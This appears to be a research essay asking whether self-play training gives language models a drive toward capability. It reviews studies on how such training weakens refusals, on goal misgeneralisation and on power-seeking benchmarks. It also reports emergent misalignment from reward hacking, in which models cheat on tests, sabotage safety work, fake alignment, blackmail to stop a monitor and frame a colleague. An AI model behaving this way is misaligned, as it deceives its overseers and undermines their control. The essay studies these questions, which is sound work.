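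In one published example, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video, with the caption "You're not watching alone", to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained agent opened an image editor and started the task.

Another example is less convincing. The user tells the agent to ask a chatbot a question on a page that the browser marks as "Not secure". Shao and colleagues report that the original agent was wary of phishing sites and that training destroyed this wariness. But the original agent clicked on the text box, waited, and then failed the task, so it may have stayed safe only because it could not use the page. Training raised the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor. An agent that finishes more of its tasks will also finish more of the unsafe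 ones. The study also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended the unsafe action. This measure should depend less on skill, and it also got worse in most categories.

### Complying with requests and seeking capability

A model that writes ransomware on request has lost restraint, whereas a general drive toward capability would appear in behavior that nobody requested. Either could occur without the other. For example, a model could refuse every request for malware and still choose needlessly hard tasks. Greater compliance might even make such a drive harder to detect, since a very compliant model should write an easy worksheet when a teacher asks for one.

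Shao and colleagues suggest that repeated self-training may strengthen a model's preference for reaching goals and pleasing users until the model neglects safety. They do not test this hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it describes eagerness to finish the user's task, which is different from a wish to become more capable.

The scores do bear on the question in one way, because they show that AZR's training changed how the models behave outside the proposer and solver roles. The harmful requests came in the ordinary Qwen chat format, without AZR's instructions for proposing or solving puzzles. If the training also created a preference for difficulty, that preference might not stay inside the proposer role either.

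### Would other training have the same effect?

Many kinds of further training make a model less likely to refuse, so posing problems may have contributed little to the decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve* does not include a control trained with RLVR on human-written problems.

Shao and colleagues examined the puzzles and solutions that AZR had produced and found nothing harmful in them. They then trained the original 7B Coder model to imitate the correct solutions from self-play. The HarmBench safe rate was 70.5% before either kind of training, 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after imitation. The imitation model's score fell more than twice as far as the self-play model's, even though it was never rewarded for writing hard puzzles.

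If imitating code solutions is a guide, retraining the base model on the results of self-play, as STP does, could weaken refusals more than keeping the self-play weights would. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove unwanted preferences through such retraining.

A model's refusal rate can fall without any change to its weights. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on a 480B Qwen model wrote notes on strategies from earlier software repairs. With these notes in the prompt, the model's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

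The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on safety depends on the type of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of seven chat models after training on harmless datasets. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Narrower datasets mostly changed compliance by a few points, but GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The HarmBench drops of 4.5 to 7.8 points after AZR training are no larger than many of these differences between seeds, so their consistent direction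 is better evidence than the size of any single drop.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing control. It compares six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or programming problems to the models they started from. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by 24.75 points for two models trained to imitate worked reasoning. Imitation also did more damage than reinforcement learning in the AZR experiment.

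On the largest test set, with 1,000 requests, however, four of the six RLVR models gave harmful answers more often after training, by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points. The average still fell because the other two models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had given harmful answers to 62.6% of these requests and so had plenty of room to improve.

One of the other four started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is also the base of an AZR model. Its results were as follows:

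| Type of request | Number | Harmful answers before RLVR | Harmful answers after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of harms | 1,000 | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech | 178 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Other harmful questions | 100 | 29.0% | 33.0% |

Over all 1,418 requests, the share of harmful answers rose by 2.6 points, from about 26.0% to 28.6%. A separate harmfulness score in Cho and colleagues' study hardly changed on three of the five request sets and fell on the other two. AZR training on the same base model lowered the HarmBench safe rate by 4.5 points. The studies used different requests, prompt formats and sampling settings, so the difference between 2.6 and 4.5 points is not evidence that self-play is worse for safety.

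Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that RLVR won't affect safety. They use the same kind of reweighting formula as Deng and colleagues, with the chance of earning the reward as the score. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, their proportions stay the same. No answer to a malware request earns a reward in mathematics training, so the formula predicts no change in the response to such a request. But the formula has the same weakness as Chae and colleagues' theorem, because it treats each prompt separately. It also assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and AZR has no such penalty.

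Training on harmless tasks may also weaken refusals through the model's reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on ordinary mathematics or coding problems, use their reasoning to get around their safety training when they receive a harmful request. AZR trains a model to reason before it answers, so something similar may have contributed to the decline.

On this evidence, the lower scores are more likely due to further training in general. The proposer's reward might have contributed to the drop or had no effect. Scoring AZR's solver-only version on the same tests would help show which.

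### Measuring power-seeking directly

Some tests come closer to the idea of a general drive. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used 76 scenarios in which a model might evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a computer system or deceive people. A judge model, GPT-4o, decided whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind. They applied the test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released reasoning model, at 16 stages of its training:

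| Stage | Answers with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final figure is well below the first. The model stopped producing such reasoning in thirteen scenarios and started in three. The score of a larger version, with 32 billion parameters, also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

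The peak is less certain because, at step 200, a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the scenarios, little better than chance. Agreement reached 88% for the final model. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that writes long reasoning traces. If the traces grew during training, some of the later decline may come from answers that were cut off. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that such reasoning in an answer does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

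OLMo's training had no proposer, so its results are not evidence about the effect of rewarding a model for posing problems. They show that ordinary RLVR does not always increase power-seeking answers overall. The result can also depend on when the model is tested, since a single test at step 200 would have suggested that RLVR makes a model more power-seeking.

No 2026 study appears to have measured refusals or power-seeking after proposer–solver training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) treats the Llama trace as an unsafe reasoning pattern that self-play could amplify from round to round, but does not test whether this happens.

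### Attempts to restore refusals

Shao and colleagues tried one remedy on the AZR version of the general 7B model. They trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers from an existing safety dataset, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% measured before self-play.

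They call this only partly effective, but it recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers the model had lost, and the remaining gap of five answers in 400 could be chance. The greater weakness is that they tested it on the model whose HarmBench score fell least, so it may not restore the Coder models' refusals to write malware, which had almost disappeared. It also requires an outside dataset.

Another proposal, from *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, is to penalise movement away from the original model during self-play, but only at the unsafe steps of a reasoning trace, so that the rest can change freely. This would need a reliable way to recognise unsafe steps, and the paper does not report a trial. A simpler experiment would restore the ordinary penalty that AZR leaves out and test whether the safety scores still fall.

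Shao and colleagues also recommend running safety tests before each update takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to. To detect a gradual decline, the tests would have to compare each version with the original model. A drop of 7 points spread evenly over 500 training steps is only 0.14 points per ten steps, far too little for a test of 400 requests to detect, so a system that compared each version only with the previous one could approve every update.

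## Experiments on whether trained behaviour spreads to new settings

The safety scores of AZR models fell on requests without the proposer or solver prompt, so self-play can change what a model does outside those two roles. No published study appears to have tested whether self-play also makes a model choose harder tasks or seek more ability. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of training, in which researchers reward a behaviour in one setting and then observe the model in another.

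### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

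This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But in every training level, fetching the coin and running to the right led to the same place and earned the same 10 points, so the reward could not favour either goal. The agents apparently learned the easier one. In a further test, they could pass through the wall at the end of the level. They reached it 114 times and ran through it each time, continuing to the right, so the wall was not their goal either.

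Agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to change the agents' behaviour. More variety was needed in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Agents still relied on the cheese's location until it could appear in quite a large region.

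A proposer's training is ambiguous in the same way, because following AZR's prompt and preferring difficulty earn the same reward. Occasionally requesting an easy puzzle, and rewarding the model for writing one, would be the equivalent of moving the coin. At AZR's batch size, 2% would be about four of the 192 proposals in each step, though nobody knows whether that would be enough for a language model.

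The comparison is limited because the CoinRun agents had no instructions to follow, whereas a pretrained language model can already follow many requests. Doing what the prompt asks may therefore be easier for a proposer to learn. We cannot determine from the reward alone what the proposer learned.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

In another game from the same study, the agents' behaviour was closer to seeking capability for its own sake. The agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Sometimes they also tried to reach the key icons in the corner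 of the screen that showed their inventory.

The agents had come to pursue a means to the reward even when it no longer helped. In self-play, ability is also a means to reward, so a model might come to seek ability even where it has no use.

However, the agents picked up keys themselves, and training reinforced this because it led to reward. In AZR, the model only writes and solves puzzles, and the training program then changes its weights. The model never chooses whether to become more capable, so the updates cannot directly reinforce that choice. A proposer that searched for material the solver had not yet mastered, as Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest, would be more like the agents that picked up keys.

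### Preferences that survive further training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training in more than one stage. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze, and most then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young then gave each of 108 agents a choice between two objects, testing each of 276 pairs in 100 mazes. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had not seen in training.

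The training reward did not specify what to do in these mazes, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Instead, Brown and Young could describe their choices fairly well by giving each object a score *s*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time, and if A scores three points more, about 95% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Rewarding the agent for reaching one object had produced consistent preferences among many others.

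It is hard to predict which preferences an agent will form. Brown and Young's agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

Agents also still valued features of their first training goal after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward. So if self-play gave a language model a preference for difficulty, later ordinary training might not remove it.

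Another result suggests that such a preference might not form at all. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value its other feature much less. An agent that already sought crosses could learn to reach red crosses without valuing red much. Similarly, a model that already writes hard puzzles on request may gain little from also preferring difficulty. This is only an analogy, since the agents were small networks that saw only mazes and coloured shapes.

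### Scenarios that invite misbehaviour

An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues as a means to another, such as avoiding shutdown to finish a task. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, supplied the 76 scenarios that Alparslan and colleagues later used to test OLMo. Comparing separately developed models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size and training data. Testing one model at successive stages of training avoids this problem.

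Most of the rise in OLMo's power-seeking answers came during preference training, before RLVR began. The later peak at RLVR step 200 may be partly noise, since such answers appeared in 35 scenarios at that step but in only 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275.

Some of the scenarios contain wording that invites the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It is asked how it would respond, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that lists covert steps may just be answering the question. In another, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must report to a boss who might replace the model. Nothing in this prompt calls for deception, so a misleading report is better evidence of an instrumental goal.

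The definition given to the judge model covers only intermediate goals that nobody explicitly requested. The model must therefore decide how much a leading question counts as a request, which may partly explain why two judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average.

Alparslan and colleagues classified 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and noted which prompts described a good cause or presented people as an obstacle. Together, these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The wording alone cannot explain the change during training, because the prompts were the same at every stage, but training could have changed how the model responded to leading questions. To check this, they statistically removed the pattern associated with harmful wording. The average score at every stage stayed the same to three decimal places. That would happen automatically if the method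 subtracted the averages first and restored them afterwards, so this check may not be informative.

A test of a proposer would likewise have to avoid prompts that encourage it to pose a hard problem. InstrumentalEval could also miss a drive towards difficulty, because it tests only for misbehaviour such as deception or evading shutdown. A model that always chose the harder of two tasks could still score zero.

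### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Better evidence that trained behaviour spreads comes from research on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked. In the best-known study, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, according to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which uses a training prompt that describes cheating as acceptable. With this prompt, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

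Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt contained hints about how to cheat. Training lasted only 24 steps. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a combination of three tests:

- an automated auditor held long conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour;
- the model had an opportunity to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system;
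- the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

With the inoculation prompt, models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

The third test is the most relevant to seeking capability. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The expansion would give the AI more influence, but the model would have to invent a violation to cause it.

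Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used the same scenario in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models to cheat, some with hints in the prompt and some after training on about 70,000 synthetic documents about cheating. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for some of the most affected models:

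| Model and source of hints | General questions about values and goals | Stopping the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.0–1.3 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 7B, prompt | 2.1–3.0 | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 32B, prompt | 1.2–3.0 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 7B, documents | 2.5–5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| OLMo 7B, both | 4.4–10.5 | 3 | 71 | 14.8 |

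In the last row, the colleague scenario accounts for about 12 of the 14.8 points. An average can therefore make a change look broad when most of the misbehaviour occurs in one situation. The results also varied between models. With both sources of hints, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned than its control, which had the same training without opportunities to cheat. For the OLMo 7B model that learned from documents alone, it was unclear how much of the misbehaviour came from cheating, because its control also became slightly worse.

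These experiments show that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on an unrelated one. But the colleague scenario combines gaining influence with harming someone. A model might accept this because it has become less honest or less concerned about people, without any added desire for influence. A test of a proposer would need to offer a way to gain ability that involved no wrongdoing.

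### Learning a set of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov obtained a very different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on many kinds of coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models had to discover how to cheat for themselves. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that earlier demonstrations had often relied on artificial help, such as prompts that ask for cheating.

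The two models learned to cheat reliably and also cheated more often in new environments, including a chess game. Yet Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no other misbehaviour, even on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes tried to disrupt the monitoring system but had already done so before training. Training the models to imitate insecure code did make both broadly misaligned, so they were not simply immune to such effects.

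The cheating spread unevenly. The models often cheated successfully when a new task resembled the training tasks. On other tasks, they tended to try one trick and then give up, even when an easy alternative was available. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive to earn reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a score to exploit. They conclude that the models had learned a set of cheating strategies, with "some light drive" to use them instead of working honestly.

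In one new task, which is directly relevant to the question of a drive toward capability, the model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than the rules allowed. It cheated more on this task as training went on, but mostly in other ways. It had apparently learned to pursue the score, but not to seek computing power in particular.

A proposer could learn similar tricks, such as adding irrelevant clauses to a theorem or convoluted steps to a program, and use them whenever someone requests a problem. To detect a general drive, researchers would need to test the proposer in many settings and see whether the preference for difficulty appears in most of them. A large effect in programming and none elsewhere would suggest learned techniques rather than a general drive.

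Yudelson and Ivanov say the negative result may be because their training was too short or too concentrated on software, or because the models were unable to find new exploits. Such results may also be more common than they appear from published work. A commenter on their post reported that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment in this way had failed and remained unpublished.

OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, its models increasingly reasoned about how a task would be graded or supervised. This happened in safety tests, capability tests and games. Such reasoning is not the same as wanting a high score, but it shows that a tendency can spread well beyond one type of task without anyone asking for it.

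### When the prompt asks for the behaviour

Inoculation prompting probably works because the prompt changes what the training teaches. A model that cheats without permission learns to break rules, and in its training text, people who break one rule often break others. If the prompt permits the cheating, the model is following instructions. A proposer that writes a hard puzzle is also following instructions, since it is explicitly prompted to write one. Writing puzzles is a respectable activity, so there is less reason to expect dishonesty or hostility to come with it.

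The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Golechha and colleagues trained the OLMo 7B model once with each of six prompts, which ranged from encouraging cheating to forbidding it. Inoculation prompts produced the worst scores on the monitor and colleague tests, the opposite of what Anthropic found. In reply to a comment, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this. Yudelson and Ivanov told their model during training that cheating was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The model kept cheating but did not become more widely misaligned.

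Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also tried to give the Llama model permission to cheat by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view in conversation, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment.

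By contrast, models trained on documents that linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences did, as expected, judge actions this way more often after they learned to cheat. The base model had no strong association between the two, so the documents had no such association to override. Whether writing hard problems leads to other behaviour may likewise depend on what the base model already associates with it, such as a patient teacher or, as in the Llama trace, someone who enjoys defeating others. Asking a trained proposer whether it likes hard problems would be a poor test, since the Llama model's stated views did not predict its behaviour after further training.

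A fixed prompt can also confine a behaviour to the setting in which the model learned it. Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that even an arbitrary prompt, if it appears throughout training, can make the model show a trained trait less when the prompt is absent, whether the trait is good or bad. Rewording the prompt during training weakens this effect, and in one experiment it restored a desired trait in new settings but also made an undesired one more common there.

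AZR uses the same instructions throughout training, which should favour a habit of posing difficult puzzles only in the puzzle-setting role. Varying the wording while still always requesting difficult puzzles could help the habit spread to other settings. Sometimes requesting and rewarding easy puzzles should instead teach the model to match difficulty to the request, which could make a general preference for difficulty less likely.

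### Do models prefer hard tasks?

Researchers can also measure preferences directly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 language models choices between tasks and made them perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedium. They chose shorter tasks when the work was dull, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of the preferences found.

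Some models already prefer harder tasks. *Task Preferences* summarises an assessment by Anthropic in which models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. Claude Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model tested, and it also preferred complex tasks that gave it more freedom. By contrast, *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks. Neither result is linked to self-play.

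Researchers could isolate the effect of posing problems by repeating the choice experiments with AZR, its base model and a version trained only as a solver. The easy and hard tasks would have to be equally long and interesting, because otherwise a model might choose the harder one because it was less tedious. With 1,000 choices per model, a difference of 5 percentage points would be a little over twice its standard error. But researchers would need several training runs of each kind to separate the effect of the proposer's reward from chance differences between runs.

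A proposer that consistently chooses hard tasks could be doing so because it believes they earn more reward. The method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) could be adapted to test this. One copy of the proposer could be trained on documents describing graders that favour hard tasks, and another on documents describing graders that favour easy ones. If each copy then chose the kind of task it had learned that graders favour, both would probably be seeking reward. If both still chose hard tasks, a preference for difficulty would be more likely, provided the documents had changed what the copies expected graders to reward.

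## What each system rewards, and whether a general drive would follow

Without a direct test of a trained proposer, any judgement about a general drive depends partly on what the training rewards. The main systems differ considerably:

| System | What earns the proposer its reward | Proposer and solver share weights? | Period over which improvement counts | What anchors the problems | Cheap way to earn reward without teaching |
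|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | A low but positive solve rate | Yes, but the final prover restarts from the base model | None; only current ability counts | Lean or Isabelle, a proved theorem and a lemma | Adding irrelevant clauses |
| Self-guided self-play | A low but positive solve rate, times the guide's score | No | None | Lean and unsolved target theorems | Padding that the guide overlooks |
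| Absolute Zero | A low but positive solve rate | Yes | None | A Python interpreter | Long, fiddly programs that cause slips |
| R-Zero | Disagreement among ten answers | No | None | Only the solver's own vote | Ambiguous questions |
| SOAR | Measured gain on hard problems | No | 10 to 20 training steps | Real competition problems | Useless questions in a set with useful ones |
| CompassPlay, coding | Predicted direction of improvement | Yes | One imagined small step | Python and 32 reference problems | Puzzles with the right direction but a negligible gain |
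| CompassPlay, Lean | The same, times novelty in the later version | No | One imagined small step | Lean and a proved seed theorem | Renaming the seed, before the novelty factor |

The last column is partly inference. Experiments have shown proposers padding theorems, writing ambiguous questions and renaming seeds. The entries for Absolute Zero, SOAR and CompassPlay's coding version are inferred from how the rewards work, and nobody has shown that proposers rely on these methods.

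The anchor, here a filter that removes invalid programs, can matter more than the reward. Pu and colleagues studied a system that rewarded the solver for agreement among its own answers, and let a growing share of invalid programs past the filter. At a share of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test puzzles held up until the share reached about 40%, so the reward can become a worse measure of correctness well before test scores fall.

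### Opposing rewards in Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, every success after the first among the solver's eight attempts lowers the proposer's reward by an eighth of a point. But on a very hard puzzle, a better solver helps the proposer because it is less likely to fail all eight attempts. Raising the solve rate from 5% to 15% doubles the expected reward, from 0.29 to 0.58. The expected reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26%, and beyond that a better solver lowers it.

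The reward can therefore favour hints on very hard puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues removed all comments from the programs, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the proposer's comments may contain hints that make some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

The proposer's maximum expected reward is about 0.65, however capable the solver is. Suppose the solver traces each step of a program correctly 99% of the time. A program of about 135 steps then has the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward. If the solver improves to 99.5% per step, the proposer can reach the same maximum with programs of about 270 steps.

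The solver's reward works the other way. The next table keeps one puzzle fixed and lets the solver improve, assuming that its answers are always in the right format:

| Solve rate on the puzzle | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for proposing it | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward for an attempt at it | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Sum | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

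An agent that valued both rewards equally would benefit from becoming more capable, but only because of its work as solver. (AZR rescales each role's rewards separately, so the real balance will be somewhat different.)

Since the two roles share weights, the model might seem likely to learn to solve puzzles badly, which would make its proposals more valuable. The training does not push it that way. Let π_θ(x) be the probability that a model with weights θ proposes puzzle x, and R(x, θ) the expected reward for proposing it. This reward depends on the weights because the same model attempts the puzzle. The average reward for proposing is

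J(θ) = Σₓ π_θ(x) R(x, θ)

and its gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σₓ R(x, θ) ∇π_θ(x) + Σₓ π_θ(x) ∇R(x, θ)

The ∇π term changes which puzzles the model proposes, while the ∇R term would change how well it solves them, making it worse at any puzzle with a solve rate above 26%. AZR's update treats the reward as a fixed score, so it uses only the ∇π term. The proposer's reward therefore trains the model to find puzzles that suit its present ability, but doesn't directly raise or lower that ability.

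### Rewards for improvement

SOAR does reward improvement, but the reward goes to a separate proposer, whose own ability to solve hard problems does not increase. Until a promotion, the program discards every trained copy of the solver and returns to the same baseline, so the proposer can be rewarded repeatedly for the same gain. If the average reward were 0.009 at each of 200 steps, it would never reach the promotion threshold of 0.01, and the solver would finish the run unchanged. A promotion ends this repetition, and Sundaram and colleagues found that promotions produced a better proposer.

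The reward in *CompassPlay* can remain high when there is little left to learn, because the cosine doesn't depend on how large the predicted improvement is. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their length as the solver improves, and the angle between them stays the same, the predicted benefit falls to a hundredth of its earlier value but the cosine doesn't change.

### Nothing extra for long-term plans

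In all these systems, the reward for a proposal arrives within one short cycle. SOAR's cycle is the longest, but even there a plan for long-term growth earns no extra reward. Suppose one set of questions immediately raises the solver's accuracy by two points but leads no further, while another teaches a notation that brings no immediate gain but would make later questions much more useful. SOAR would reward only the first set. The program would discard the copy of the solver that had learned the notation unless a promotion happened to select it. SOAR's proposer also receives the same prompt at every step, so the prompt doesn't show whether the solver is a beginner or has already been promoted four times.

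In self-guided self-play, a proposer that planned ahead might hold the solver back. Bailey and colleagues found that, for the last 300 target theorems the solver proved, the statements written for a target were more often suitable for training as the solver came closer to proving that target. Once the solver proves a target, the proposer stops receiving it, so the proposer could earn more in the long run if targets stayed nearly solved. But each statement's reward depends only on the round in which it appears, so training does not reinforce this plan either.

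Short cycles do not prevent a model from having long-term aims. A model could acquire such aims in pretraining or as a side effect of learning something else. The rewards for proposing problems would not specifically strengthen these aims, but they might not remove them if the aims did not make the proposals worse.

### The case for a general drive

The case for a general drive is strongest for Absolute Zero, because the finished model keeps the weights that both rewards have shaped. At the published batch size, the model trains on about 96,000 of its own proposals in 500 steps. These include string manipulation, dynamic programming and calculating the area of a triangle. The proposals that earn the most reward are those the model itself finds difficult but not impossible, whatever their topic. A general preference for such problems would therefore earn reward on all of these topics, and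 might be easier to learn than a separate technique for each kind of program.

The other half of the batch rewards the model for solving these problems. A model that preferred difficult problems and wanted to master them would do well in both roles, and these two preferences together would come close to a drive toward capability. The fall in safety scores also shows that AZR's training can affect behaviour outside the two roles.

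A desire for capability could also arise indirectly. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves whatever their goals, unless something counteracted it. His opening example is a robot built to play chess. A system that plans ahead can recognise that changing itself will affect everything it does later, so a single improvement can help it many times. On this argument, training would only need to give a model an ordinary goal, such as solving puzzles, and planning would lead it to seek greater capability as a means to that goal.

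Whether self-improvement is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose it has time for N puzzles and solves a share p of them. It could instead spend the time for k puzzles on practice, which would raise its success rate to q. Practice is worthwhile if

(N − k)q > Np

or equivalently

N > kq / (q − p)

If practice takes as long as ten puzzles and raises the success rate from 60% to 75%, N must be greater than 50 for practice to increase the number of puzzles solved. A system whose only goal is to solve the current puzzle has no reason to practise. Each of AZR's rewards concerns a single response, so Omohundro's argument applies only if the model has goals about what happens after that response. It might have such goals, because its pretraining text contains many descriptions of people who study now to succeed later. Further training on long tasks could also teach it to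 plan ahead.

In Omohundro's argument, capability is a means to another goal, so the model might stop seeking it once it had enough. The argument therefore supports a tendency to acquire useful abilities more than a tendency to seek difficulty for its own sake. It applies to any capable planner with goals, so blaming self-play in particular would require showing that posing problems made the model plan further ahead or give more weight to the results.

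### The case against

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we can't infer what a trained agent wants from its reward function, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for throwing away rubbish, training strengthens the computations that led it to pick up the rubbish. The robot may come to value a clean room without valuing the reward signal. If it has never pressed a button that gives it reward directly, training can't have reinforced pressing the button.

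In AZR, the update strengthens the planning and coding that led to a suitably difficult puzzle. The solver improves only after the response has ended, so the model can propose a successful puzzle without thinking about becoming more capable. It is therefore much more likely to learn to write intricate code than to learn to want its own improvement.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out a general drive. If some of the model's successful plans came from a liking for hard problems, training could strengthen that liking along with the programming techniques. The argument shows only that we can't infer a model's motives from its reward formula. To learn its motives, we would need to find out which computations the training had strengthened.

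AZR's constant prompt is another reason to doubt that a general drive would follow. A model that follows the prompt's instructions has little need to acquire a preference for difficulty, and any habit it does learn may be limited to the role the prompt assigns.

Training the proposer has a small effect on test scores, as the solver-only runs showed. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding rewards for complex code and for puzzles that differed from earlier ones, but neither helped much. These results suggest that rewards for posing problems contribute little to the model's ability, but they are weak evidence about its preferences.

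R-Zero may train its proposer too little to create a new preference. The proposer receives only five updates per round, or 15 over three rounds, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. AZR is a better test because it uses 500 updates and no such penalty. SOAR can train its proposer for up to 200 steps, but the finished solver would not have any resulting preference.

The case against a drive looks stronger for the published systems, mainly because a model can earn the reward with a habit tied to the prompt. This is a judgement about what the training makes likely, and evidence from the models could prove it wrong.

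### Where the arguments part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the habit of writing hard puzzles depends on the prompt. To test this, researchers could remove every request for difficulty from AZR's proposer prompt, including the description of the puzzle as an I.Q. test, and leave the rest unchanged. They could then give the edited prompt to the fully trained model and to the version trained only as a solver, and use the same separate model to measure how hard each one's puzzles are. If only the fully trained model kept writing hard puzzles, its habit would not depend on those requests. It could still depend on the remaining instructions and the required format, so the next step would be to ask for puzzles in ordinary language.

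Bailey and colleagues say they observed the drift towards padded theorems only because they trained for longer than earlier studies did. Short runs may also miss changes in what a model prefers. After 200 steps, AZR's 7B and 14B models were still improving on tests similar to their training puzzles, while the 3B model had levelled off, so larger models may gain more from long runs.

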